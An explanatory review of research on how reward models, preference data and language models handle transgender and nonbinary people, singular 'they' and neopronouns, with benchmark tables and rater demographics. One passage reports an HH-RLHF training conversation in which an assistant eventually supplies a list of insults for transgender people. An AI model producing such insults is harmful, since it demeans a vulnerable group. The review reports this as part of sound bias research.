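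A text can also show negative regard without being hostile. In one example, a Llama 13B model after DPO continued a sentence about a bigender person named Gentle by saying that she feared her bosses would find out and fire her. The classifier put the probability of negative regard above 90%, but a sympathetic writer could have written it. The researchers read samples of texts that had turned sharply negative after DPO and found that social rejection and hardship were among the most common themes, along with sexual content.

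### How much relevant preference data was there?

All of these models learned from the same three preference datasets. Ovalle and colleagues searched them for words such as "transgender", "non-binary" and "genderqueer":

| Dataset | Matching examples |
|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit posts and comments) | 1,043 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 250 |
| OASST (OpenAssistant conversations) | 12 |

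The search would miss texts that use only the phrase "trans people", so the true numbers are probably higher. The content of the matches may matter more than their number. The SHP matches include arguments about transgender athletes. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user asks for insults for transgender people and the assistant eventually supplies a list. In another, the assistant responds to abuse of transgender people by saying the same things about cisgender people.

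Such examples can be useful in DPO, which trains the model on both the chosen and the rejected answer. SFT on the same data uses only the chosen answers, so if both answers are bad, the model learns to copy the less bad one. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that this may explain why combining SFT and DPO amplified bias, but they did not test this by training models without these examples.

### Why did another study find the opposite?

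Fernandes and colleagues started with 550 first-person sentences about fairness. They wrote 26 variants of each, changing the pronoun, the number of people or the stated gender, so the nine language models judged 14,850 sentences in total.

Eight of the nine models showed a significant preference for nonbinary people over men. The preference was about 10 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini and, excluding Grok 4, was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, at almost 30 points. Women usually ranked between the two groups, and all nine models favoured them over men.

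This is leniency more than good judgment, because the correct label for half of the original sentences is "unfair", as in "I deserve a pet from my parents because I am not responsible." Llama 3.1 8B was 8 to 9 points less accurate when the sentence mentioned a nonbinary person than when it mentioned a man or a woman. The test is also weak evidence about pronouns, because the nonbinary variants state the identity outright, as in "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise".

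The two findings are compatible because one study compared hostile generalisations about groups, while the other asked for a verdict on what particular people did or felt they deserved. Both results could even have the same cause. If a model's training text mentions transgender and nonbinary people mostly in discussions of prejudice and equal rights, the model may learn to associate them with both hostile statements and the word "fair". Fernandes and colleagues propose the link with fairness as a conjecture, and nobody appears to have tested the combined explanation.

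The models differ too, since the implicit-reward study used small ones from 2023 and the moral-judgment study used later chatbots, including GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4 Fast.

Question format is another possible reason, since one study named two groups in the prompt and the other presented one person at a time. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting aid. The median model always split the money equally when race or gender was the obvious difference between the people, but when their circumstances also differed, it did so in only 2% of race cases and 28% of gender cases.

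But format effects do not always carry over to other settings. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe a charitable-aid benchmark in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. They looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models, and did not find it. The order of the candidates mattered as much as any demographic difference they measured. A rerun of the WinoQueer test should therefore swap the order of the groups in the prompt.

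### How do dedicated reward models score identity groups?

There is less evidence about transgender and nonbinary people from dedicated reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven of them on BBQ, a set of questions that check whether a model answers with stereotypes. It gives exact figures by group for only one, BEAVER, which never chose the "unknown" answer. With questions whose correct answer was "unknown" removed, guessing between the other two answers would give 50%. BEAVER was right 44.2% of the time on questions about transgender people, 44.1% on those about men and 50.4% on those about women. It did no worse on questions about transgender people than on those about men, but because it performed no better than guessing, these results are weak evidence about bias.

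Scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary showed that common words tend to score higher, and it can also show how reward models score the names of groups. Christian, Kirk and colleagues used this method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scoring about 128,000 tokens for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma model. Because the method covers every token, researchers do not have to guess in advance which words might reveal a bias.

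A 3-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.2 gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of any token as an answer to what is "the greatest thing ever". Only a fragment of computer code scored lower. A Gemma-based model put "blacks" near the bottom, among words for violent crimes. The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where people choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Among about 7,500 items, "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking but had an average rank of 6,591 across the ten reward models.

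The name of a group is a strange answer to that question, so a low score alone doesn't prove prejudice. A fair comparison would include words such as "heterosexuals" and "whites". But when the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring short token sequences, "Jews" appeared for both the "worst thing ever" and the "greatest". That suggests a penalty for mentioning the group at all, whether the answer praises or insults it.

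Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training is the cause. If words for minorities appear mostly in answers that labellers rejected as offensive, a reward model may learn to penalise the words themselves. They compare this with hate-speech detectors that flag harmless text because it names a minority. The same fault could inflate the toxicity rates reported by Ovalle and colleagues, whose classifier flagged as toxic 42.3% of DPO models' texts about genderfluid people and 0.1% of those about men.

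Christian and colleagues emphasise examples about sexuality, race and religion. If reward models treat "transgender" and "nonbinary" the same way, they would give lower scores to helpful answers that use those words. But a penalty on the word "transgender" alone would also lower the scores of hostile statements about transgender people, which is the opposite of the WinoQueer result, so the two findings should not count as evidence for the same bias.

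### Does it matter who is speaking?

Reward models can respond strongly to a stated gender, but the main test covers only men and women. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues added "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of the answer. The test therefore measures how a model scores an answer whose writer states a gender, not whether a user who states a gender is treated differently.

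One reward model, trained on Reddit legal advice, preferred an answer with the "woman" prefix to the same answer with the "man" prefix about 90% of the time. It also preferred the "man" prefix to no prefix 93% of the time, so much of the effect may be a preference for personal introductions. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data, whose answers are machine-written, usually preferred no prefix.

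The bias seems to come largely from the preference data. Before training, the underlying language models had different preferences about the prefixes, but after training on Reddit data they all favoured "woman". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) attributes value biases to pretraining. Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect by adding three copies of each training pair with random prefixes and the original label. Training with race prefixes also somewhat reduced the bias for gender prefixes, so the method might work for "I am nonbinary." even if that prefix was not in the training data.

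### Has anyone tested neopronouns?

Apparently not on a reward model. Tests of neopronouns, such as *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), measure what language models write.

A researcher could test whether a reward model penalizes the word "xe" itself or its association with nonbinary people by scoring answers that differ only in whether they call Alex "xe" or "he". The answers would follow three versions of a prompt: one that says nothing about Alex's gender, one that says Alex is nonbinary, and one that says Alex uses xe/xem. If "xe" scored lower by the same amount every time, the model would probably be penalizing a rare word regardless of what the prompt said about Alex. If the penalty grew when the prompt said that Alex was nonbinary, associations with nonbinary people would be a more likely cause. After the third prompt, "xe" should score higher than "he".

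## How well do the underlying language models handle singular "they" and neopronouns?

The best chatbots tested in 2025 nearly always used the right pronoun when the prompt stated it, even if it was a neopronoun such as "xe". Language models tested in 2023 did so about a third of the time for "they" and less than a tenth of the time for neopronouns. Smaller models still do worse, and even strong ones often stop using a neopronoun in open-ended writing.

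A reward model begins as one of these language models, so it starts with what that model has learned about pronouns. If that model treats "xe" as a typo or singular "they" as plural, preference training has to correct the mistake, but probably few preference pairs depend on a pronoun.

### What does a reward model inherit?

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares ten leading reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The researchers used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" and ranked possible one-word answers by the scores each model gave them. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower, with effect sizes of about 0.4. The underlying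 language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words before reward-model training.

The ten models also differed in their preference data, so the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference pairs and training settings for both. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With a second dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many pairs.

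The study tested words about achievement, relationships and five moral values, but not pronouns. It therefore shows that a starting model can influence a reward model's scores, but not that it does so for "they".

The English results for "they" are weak evidence about whether reward models inherit pronoun preferences from the underlying language models. Skywork-8B, ArmoRM-8B and INF-ORM-70B all come from the Llama 3 family. Without an instruction in the prompt, ArmoRM leaned towards "they" and the other two towards "he", so models from the same family can differ. With the instruction, the three gave similar results, and all leaned less towards "they" than the two models from other families did. Inheritance could explain that pattern, but so could differences in preference data. The reward models trained for the inheritance study are public, and using them to score "he" and "they" sentences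 would be a much better test.

### What could models do in 2022 and 2023?

A Swedish eye-tracking study found no sign that readers had more difficulty processing the gender-neutral pronoun "hen" than "han" (he) or "hon" (she). In *How Conservative are Language Models?*, Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022) gave the study's 384 sentence pairs to a Swedish version of BERT, an early language model, and translated them for the English and Danish versions. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text less predictable. Compared with the gendered versions of the sentences, perplexity was 1.8 times as high for "hen", 1.49 times as high for English "they" and 2.37 times as high for "xe".

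An older program for matching pronouns to people found the right person in 44% of WinoGender sentences with "he", 43% with "she" and 28% with "they". It never found the right person for "xe", which it usually failed to recognise as referring to anybody.

Changing pronouns had less effect in a third test, where models had to decide whether one English sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Replacing the gendered pronouns with "they" or "xe" lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and replacing full stops with exclamation marks had a similar effect. This suggests that the models could sometimes understand a sentence despite an unexpected pronoun.

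*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tested whether models would use a pronoun they had just been given. A typical item begins "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself" and then leaves a gap to fill: "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___?" The researchers compared pronouns from 11 sets in each gap and counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. They created 3.8 million items by varying the names, pronouns, sentences and wording of the pronoun declaration.

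Average accuracy was 75.9% for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Picking one of the 11 pronoun sets at random would give about 9%, so these models did slightly worse than chance on neopronouns. Their bias toward other pronouns was strong enough to override the declared ones.

Accuracy on "they" varied widely between models. When the declaration listed all five forms, OPT-6.7b chose "they" correctly 94.2% of the time and LLaMA-7B 92.5%, but GPT-J, a model of about the same size, did so only 33.4% of the time. Giving LLaMA-7B 20 worked examples raised its accuracy on neopronouns from 16.5% to 64.7%, but lowered its accuracy on "they" to 80.7%.

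### How much had changed by 2025?

Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, repeated the gap-filling test with five newer models:

| Model | "He" | "They" | "Xe" | Average of eight neopronouns | Same average, with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 100% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 71.5% | 73.9% | 94.3% |
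| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 61.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 30.7% | 89.1% |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had no general difficulty with neopronouns. Claude was even less accurate with "he" than with "xe".

DeepSeek-V3's low scores don't show a problem with neopronouns either, because it scored even lower on "he". A model of that size can use "he" in a sentence, so it probably misinterpreted the task or answered in the wrong format. With examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 77.9% for "he" and 99.7% for "they".

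The two Qwen models are more informative because both were fairly accurate with "he" but much less accurate with neopronouns. Developers often build open reward models on models smaller than the leading chatbots, so results like these may be a better guide than GPT-4o's near-perfect scores to how well a reward model's underlying model handles pronouns.

### Do models keep using a neopronoun when they write freely?

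Language models handle singular "they" and neopronouns much less reliably than "he" and "she". The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* tested 22 models on 200 sentence openings, each in 11 versions with different pronouns. One version, about a school janitor who also writes, includes the words "aer gained some fame for aer debut novel". The model continues the text, and the researchers check whether the pronouns in the continuation belong to the same set as those in the opening.

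Averaged over all 11 sets, accuracy was 75% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 73% for GPT-4o, 22% for GPT-2 and 19% for Zephyr. Most large models exceeded 90% for "he" and "she". The best also exceeded 90% for "they", while mid-ranking models scored between 60% and 80%.

The researchers write that even the most advanced models rarely exceed 50% on neopronouns, but their own averages imply that the top models did better. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 75% across eleven pronoun sets, so even if it scored 100% on "he", "she" and "they", it must have averaged about 66% on the other eight.

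When a model replaced a neopronoun, it usually wrote "he" or "she". "Ae", "co" and "thon" often became "he", while "xe" and "ze" more often became "she". Some models, including Claude 3 and GPT-4, used "they" moderately often, and Gemini 1.5 Flash used it most. Replacing "xe" with "they" avoids assigning a gender but still ignores the pronoun in the text.

The test also counts a continuation with no pronoun as a failure, even if it misgenders nobody. For example, GPT-4o continued "The auditor for my piece will read the book by emself, and" with "the auditor will provide feedback independently". Almost half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's continuations had no pronouns, which largely explains its low accuracy. This scoring rule is also one reason GPT-4o did much better on the gap-filling test, which required a pronoun and listed the right forms.

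Models rarely chose gender-neutral pronouns on their own. After prompts such as "My friend is a doctor", "they" seldom made up more than 10% of the pronouns. For Claude 4 Sonnet, 2% of the pronouns were "they" and 72% were "she". No model wrote a neopronoun unless the prompt contained one.

The overall index combines seven such tests into a score out of 100, with GPT-4o first at 73 and Vicuna last at 49. The index is less useful than the separate results. Its pronoun component is 1 / (1 + CV), where CV is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the pronoun sets divided by the mean. A model with 20% accuracy on every set would therefore get a perfect score, because its CV would be zero. The occupation component leaves out "they" and gives the highest score to a model that uses the other ten sets equally often. A model loses points for calling an unknown doctor "she" more often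 than "xe", even though few people would consider that usage unfair.

### Can models tell singular "they" from plural "they"?

A reward model that reads "they" as plural might score the doctor answer lower because a second doctor seems to have appeared from nowhere. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested this ability with 174 Reddit comments. More than 40 combinations of model and prompt, and 73 people, sorted each "they" into one of three categories:

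- plural, for a group of people
- generic, for anyone who fits a description, as in "any expert worth their salt"
- specific singular, for one particular person who is nonbinary or whose gender the reader doesn't know

| Who labelled the comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best individual person | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3, the best model | 94.5% |
| Majority vote of 48 people with language training | 86.2% |
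| Average of the 20 best people who passed an attention check | 78.5% |

Models have improved quickly. GPT-3 did poorly on an earlier version of the task in 2022, and Claude Sonnet first passed 80% in late 2024.

Kimi K3 labelled every plural "they" correctly but was significantly less accurate on the specific singular, which gave people little difficulty. It still did no worse on the specific singular than the 20 selected people. Some of the human errors are debatable, because the instructions classed words like "everyone" as plural and many people labelled them generic. Accepting those answers would have raised the human average by only about a point.

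Hartmann excluded comments where the meaning of "they" was unclear, so this test can't show whether models recognise unclear uses, where a reward model would have a good reason to prefer another pronoun. When the meaning is clear, the best current models rarely confuse singular and plural "they". If a reward model built on such a model scores "they" lower, misreading it as a plural is unlikely to be the main reason.

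### Why are neopronouns harder?

Researchers have proposed three explanations for language models' errors with singular "they" and neopronouns: neopronouns are rare in training text, tokenizers split them into fragments, and models associate certain names with "he" or "she".

Rarity is the most obvious one. Hossain and colleagues counted documents in C4, a large collection of web text used for training, and the table sets their counts beside the accuracy of the 2023 models:

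| Pronoun | Accuracy | Documents in C4 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| she | 76.3% | 348.0 |
| he | 75.4% | 552.7 |
| they | 34.2% | 769.3 |
| thon | 18.1% | 2.1 |
| xe | 14.1% | 2.5 |
| ze | 9.5% | 1.8 |
| ey | 9.0% | 15.8 |
| e | 5.9% | 248.7 |
| co | 2.1% | 172.0 |
| ae | 2.0% | 5.4 |
| vi | 1.0% | 12.9 |

"He" appears in about 220 times as many documents as "xe", but among the neopronouns, document counts are a poor predictor of accuracy. Models were much worse at using "co" than "xe", even though "co" appears in about 70 times as many documents. This is probably because "co" usually means something else, such as Colorado in an address. Similarly, "e" is often just a letter, and the top search results for "they" used it as a plural. Document counts include these other uses, but a model needs examples of the word as a singular pronoun.

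The second explanation concerns tokens. Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs side by side. A common word such as "himself" can become a single token this way. "Xemself" is too rare for that, so a tokenizer might build it from pieces that are common in other words:

xemself → x + em + self

Tokenizers differ in how they split neopronouns into pieces. The pieces also occur in thousands of unrelated words, so they carry little information about the pronoun until the model combines them. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research that found this splitting worsens how models represent neopronouns.

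Splitting can't be the whole explanation. Most tokenizers probably keep "co" and "e" whole because they are so short, yet these two were among the hardest neopronouns for the models tested in 2023. Those models were also most accurate on reflexive forms like "xemself" (12.5%), which are the longest, and least accurate on subject forms like "xe" (3.2%).

Brandl and colleagues found signs that a model can recognize an unfamiliar pronoun as a pronoun. In the first layer of Swedish BERT, the representation of "hen" was about as different from those of "han" and "hon" as the representation of the word for "book" was. By the middle layers, it had moved close to them. Sentences with "hen" were still less predictable to the model than sentences with "han" or "hon".

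The third explanation is that models have memorised which pronouns go with which names. In the 2023 test, when a person's stated pronoun was "he", models used it correctly 92.1% of the time if the person had a male name and 34.7% of the time if the person had a female name. For neopronouns, the ten names with the best results were all unisex and included "True" and "Freedom", while the ten with the worst included "Katherine" and "Margaret".

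In newer models, the gender associated with a person's name can still affect how the model interprets their pronouns. Tang and colleagues gave models short texts such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and asked whether the person was male, female or non-binary. When the text used neopronouns, DeepSeek-V3 gave the expected answer, "non-binary", 99.5% of the time for female names but 70.1% for male names. When the text used "he", Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" 98.5% of the time for male names but 41.7% for female names.

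Some of those answers may be reasonable guesses rather than errors because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, a person's pronouns don't determine their gender identity. But names have a large enough effect that a test of reward models should use several kinds of name. A penalty for "xe" measured only on sentences about Katherine could be much smaller, or absent, in sentences about Taylor.

### Role nouns and German inclusive forms

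A model that can use "they" correctly on request may still rarely produce it otherwise. Bartl and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The athlete was waiting on the steps. It was obvious that" and measured the probability that "he", "she" or "they" came next. The prompts used 37 sets of nouns, each with a masculine, feminine and neutral form, such as "sportsman", "sportswoman" and "athlete".

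After a neutral noun, Qwen2.5-32B was almost nine times as likely to continue with "he" as with "they", and "she" was also more likely than "they". A larger model from the same family used "they" correctly in 94% of Tang and colleagues' items, where the prompt stated which pronoun to use. The difference mostly reflects the models' default wording, because the first test did not specify a pronoun.

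The model did better with plural nouns, which don't need a singular "they". After "athletes", the most likely continuation was "people", but "men" was still three times as likely as "women".

The German results showed a stronger masculine default. The researchers tested the eight forms of nouns such as "Akademiker" on one 7-billion-parameter model. "Männer" (men) was the most likely continuation after every form, even the feminine one. Compared with the masculine form, the inclusive forms did make "Frauen" (women) and "Personen" (persons) more likely, and of these forms the gender star raised the probability of "Frauen" the most.

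When the model wrote its own continuation, it usually followed an inclusive form with a neutral expression and often repeated the phrase it had been given. A paired form such as "Akademikerinnen und Akademiker" tended to produce another paired form. The pilot had only 160 continuations and one annotator, but it suggests that even a small model can recognise these forms and keep using them. A low reward for the gender star would therefore need an explanation other than the symbol making the word unreadable.

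*Do language models practice what they preach?* tested English role nouns and singular "they", and found that models used neutral forms more often when the prompt discussed language choice more explicitly. When asked for "natural" or "correct" language, the models made choices most like the ones they made when asked to follow conservative values. Bartl and colleagues cite similar findings for BERT, whose choices of role nouns most resembled those of people with moderate to conservative views.

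If a developer asks a language-model judge for its opinion of inclusive language, the answer may be more favourable than the judge's scores suggest, though it could also be less favourable. A simple experiment could check this by comparing the judge's stated opinions and scores on the same answers.

### Does a low score mean the model doesn't understand?

How well a reward model handles "xe" doesn't necessarily determine how it scores the word. A model could interpret "xe" correctly and still score it lower because people preferred other answers in the training data. It could also misinterpret "xe" and score it the same as "he" if pronouns have little effect on its scores.

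Maths problems provide some evidence about understanding of pronouns alone, because the correct answer is the same whichever pronoun is used. GIFI took 100 problems that were each about one named person and replaced the name with each of the 11 pronouns. The stronger models were about equally accurate with all of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved more than 80 of the problems in every version.

One apparent failure came from a fault in the test. DeepSeek R1 produced long, confused reasoning about a problem in which Jack buys books and then "vi sells vir back at the end of the year". The original sentence presumably had "he sells them back", where "them" meant the books. The automatic replacement changed "them" to a pronoun for a person, so the confusion was justified.

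The same approach would work for reward models. A researcher could write a prompt such as "Alex uses xe/xem. Alex told Sam that xe would bring the cake. Who is bringing it?" and score the answers "Alex" and "Sam". Neither answer contains a pronoun, so a higher score for "Alex" would suggest that the reward model can interpret "xe". The researcher could then score "Xe will bring the cake" against "He will bring the cake". If the model passed the first test but scored "he" higher in the second, the cause would probably not be an inability to interpret "xe".

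Implicit rewards exaggerate changes in very rare words. Suppose training raises the probability of "they" from 10% to 12% and that of "xe" from one in a million to one in 100,000. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.18 for "they" and 2.3 for "xe", so "xe" appears to have gained far more, although the chatbot would still almost never write it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports this problem with meaningless tokens and solves it by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In this example, the result is 0.02 for "they" and about 0.00001 for "xe".

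That correction works well for finding the changes that most affect ordinary output, but it would hide almost any change to neopronouns. It would be better to measure neopronouns after a prompt that states the person's pronoun. If that pronoun is "xe", a model that processes the prompt correctly is likely to use it, and a user might notice a change in its probability.

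## Whose preferences are in the training data?

Most preference data comes from people about whom developers publish very little, and a growing share comes from other language models. In six of the projects that published their raters' demographics, between 0% and 5% of respondents were nonbinary. There is little evidence on whether a rater's gender, age or politics affects the choice between "he" and "they".

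### Who the known raters are

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to rate chatbot answers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They also compared these participants with the raters in five earlier projects:

| Project | Respondents | Women | Nonbinary | Under 35 | University degree | Main countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summarisation | 21 | 62% | 0% | 43% (under 30) | 85% | US 60% |
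| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 19 | 42% | 5% | 74% | 89% | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness and harmlessness | 28 | 46% | 0% | 46% | 71% | US 100% |
| Anthropic, attempts to provoke harmful answers | 115 | 52% | 0.9% | 25% | 64% | US 100% |
| DeepMind, Sparrow chatbot | 533 | 54% | 1% | 48% | 100% | UK 100% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 48% | 1.4% | 50% | 59% | US 26%, UK 23% |

In the five earlier projects combined, about seven of 716 respondents were nonbinary. Both OpenAI surveys were voluntary. Only 19 of about 40 raters answered the one for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, so the 5% reported there is one person. The 28 Anthropic raters, none of them nonbinary, supplied more than 80% of the feedback for their project.

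These figures are weak evidence of how much raters support singular "they", since plenty of men and women use it. Native language might matter as much as gender. Tagalog and Bengali, the most widely spoken languages of the Philippines and Bangladesh, each use a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so some InstructGPT raters may have had different intuitions about English pronouns than American raters.

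Developers also influence the labels through the raters they choose. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic criteria. It selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers' rankings, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. For the final evaluations, it instructed raters that a helpful answer doesn't assume extra context and a harmless one avoids biased language. A rater could take either rule as a reason to mark down "he" for a doctor of unknown gender, or might not think of pronouns at all.

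### How much is undisclosed

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed public documents about GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The developers usually explained what raters had to do, but said little about how they selected and trained raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. They disclosed less about human feedback for recent releases. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and lists who these workers are as one of the field's open questions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) states that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for design choices such as how to select raters.

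Even a developer that wants to publish demographics can miss nonbinary raters if it relies on a recruitment platform's records. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in chatbots' writing, recruited 1,060 participants through Prolific and asked for their gender. Prolific's records listed 24 of them as male or female although they had chosen another answer in the study, such as "non-binary" or "prefer not to say".

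### When a model writes the labels

Chalkidis also describes a growing reliance on feedback from language models. In one approach, a developer writes a set of principles, prompts a model to follow them, and uses its responses as the preferred answers in training pairs. In another, a model compares two answers and picks the better one.

A judge model has no age or gender, but it learned its preferences from human text, earlier raters and its developer's instructions. It's also a poor substitute for a varied group of people. When Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to sort participants' descriptions of their ethnicity, it classified "american" as white, and they had to check the results by hand.

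A judge can also turn a slight preference into a large one. If human raters choose "they" in 52% of otherwise equal pairs, the reward difference that best fits their labels is ln(52/48), or 0.08. A judge with an equally slight preference might give the same verdict every time. The labels would then favour "they" in 100% of pairs, and the reward difference would keep growing as long as training continued. Real judges are less consistent than that, but they don't disagree with one another the way human raters do.

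Reward models trained on model-written labels don't all have the same pronoun preference. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, list the training data of nine reward models, including Eurus-RM-7B and ArmoRM-8B from the English pronoun tests. Both used UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled. Yet without an instruction in the prompt, Eurus favoured "they" over "he" far more strongly than ArmoRM did.

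### Raters can only choose from what they see

A rater who prefers "they" can't express that preference if both answers say "he". Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this problem for broader values in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement about which answers were best. But when 21 language models each wrote four answers to the same everyday prompts, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none emphasising economic and physical security.

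The problem could be worse for pronouns. In the earlier tests of chatbots' default writing, "they" made up 2% of Claude 4 Sonnet's pronouns. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of using "they", only about 4% of pairs (2 × 0.02 × 0.98) would contrast it with another pronoun. Neopronouns would hardly ever appear.

Zhang and colleagues largely solved their version of the problem by asking a model for four answers "that represent diverse values", which raised the average share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. A developer could ask for varied pronouns in the same way.

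### Do different people give different labels?

Preferences sometimes differ between demographic groups, but the evidence isn't about pronouns. PRISM participants rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot's answers. Li and colleagues found that men, women and nonbinary people differed most clearly on safety and on whether answers reflected their values, with no clear difference on creativity or factual accuracy. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, 550 raters chose between two possible actions in a series of scenarios, and their choices were consistent across all the demographic groups recorded.

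The demographic data in the table above doesn't show what raters think of singular "they". Age, politics and education may be related to that attitude, but using them to predict it would be guesswork. To find out whether the attitude affects labels, a researcher would have to ask raters about pronouns and then have them compare answers that differ only in the pronoun.

Community Alignment is an easier place to start, because raters explained their choice in 44% of its annotations. A researcher could search those explanations for comments about pronouns. If almost nobody mentions pronouns, any pronoun preference in the labels probably comes from something else in the answers, or from a reaction that raters don't notice.

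### What one averaged reward learns

Suppose 100 raters compare the two doctor answers, which differ only in "he" and "they". Five strongly prefer "they" and choose it 98% of the time, which corresponds to a personal reward difference of about 4. The other 95 hardly care. What the reward model learns depends almost entirely on how those 95 respond:

| What the 95 raters do | Share of labels for "they" | Learned reward for "they" minus "he" |
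|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 52.4% | 0.10 |
| Choose "he" 53% of the time | 49.6% | −0.02 |
| Half mark a tie, half choose at random | 54.6% | 0.18 |
| All mark a tie | 98% | 3.9 |

In the last two rows, the developer discards ties before training. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, although its labelling interface encouraged raters to mark ties when answers were similar in quality. Discarding ties gives the few people with a strong preference far more influence.

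In the second row, the majority's slight habit of choosing "he" outweighs the minority's strong preference for "they". Averaging the strength of each rater's preference would give 0.05 × 4 − 0.95 × 0.12, or about 0.09 in favour of "they". But ordinary labels record only which answer the rater chose, so the learned reward slightly favours "he".

The 95 raters may well have such a habit. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give answers on subjects about which they have no real opinion, and that the resulting errors can lean in one direction instead of cancelling out. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a conversation was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

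The example also leaves out people who strongly prefer "he", or who dislike the whole subject. One PRISM participant, asked for their gender, used the free-text box to complain about "this wokery". Five such raters could cancel the effect of the five who want "they".

The 52.4% in the first row would be hard to distinguish from an even split in real data. Doing so would take about 1,700 pairs that differ only in the pronoun, and ordinary preference data has few such pairs.

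### Which groups do reward models agree with?

Li and colleagues tested nine reward models on the PRISM ratings. They paired the answers each participant had rated and counted how often the reward model ranked a pair the same way the participant did. They then calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement for each of nine attributes: age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location.

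Gender gaps were small, from 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points, and statistically significant for four of the nine models. Gaps between religious groups were 7.8 to 16.1 points, but some of those groups were tiny, with three Sikh participants, for example. The gap between the highest and lowest groups also tends to be larger by chance when there are ten groups than when there are three.

The nonbinary group had only 20 people, who wrote 448 prompts. Those prompts give at most about 1,100 pairs, so the group's agreement rate has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, or more if each person tended to make similar choices across pairs. A modest disadvantage for nonbinary users could easily go unnoticed.

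Another test by Li and colleagues appears to show a clearer disadvantage. They had models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions in the role of someone from a particular group. The average reward was −5.47 for answers written as a woman, −5.57 as a man and −6.02 as a nonbinary person. But these answers reflect how a language model portrays nonbinary people, which could be a stereotype. They also differ in content, so the result doesn't show that the reward model penalises neutral wording.

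### Reading opinions from rewards

Elle took a different approach in *Reward Model Perspectives*, using opinion surveys. Seven reward models scored every possible answer to a survey question, such as how likely it is that robots will do the respondent's job within 30 years. Elle converted the scores into a distribution of opinions:

share for an option = e^(its reward) / sum of e^(reward) over all options

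The study then compared this distribution with the answers that 60 groups of Americans gave to 493 questions. A match of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they differ as much as possible.

The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were largely the same. These included people from the American South, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000. The groups they matched worst included some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

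The formula's output depends on the scale of the rewards, which is arbitrary. Rewards of 0.2 and 0 for two options become shares of 55% and 45%, but multiplying both rewards by ten makes the shares 88% and 12%. A model with small differences between its scores will therefore produce nearly even shares and match groups whose members disagree. This could explain some of the results, so they are weak evidence that reward models reflect the opinions of any particular group.

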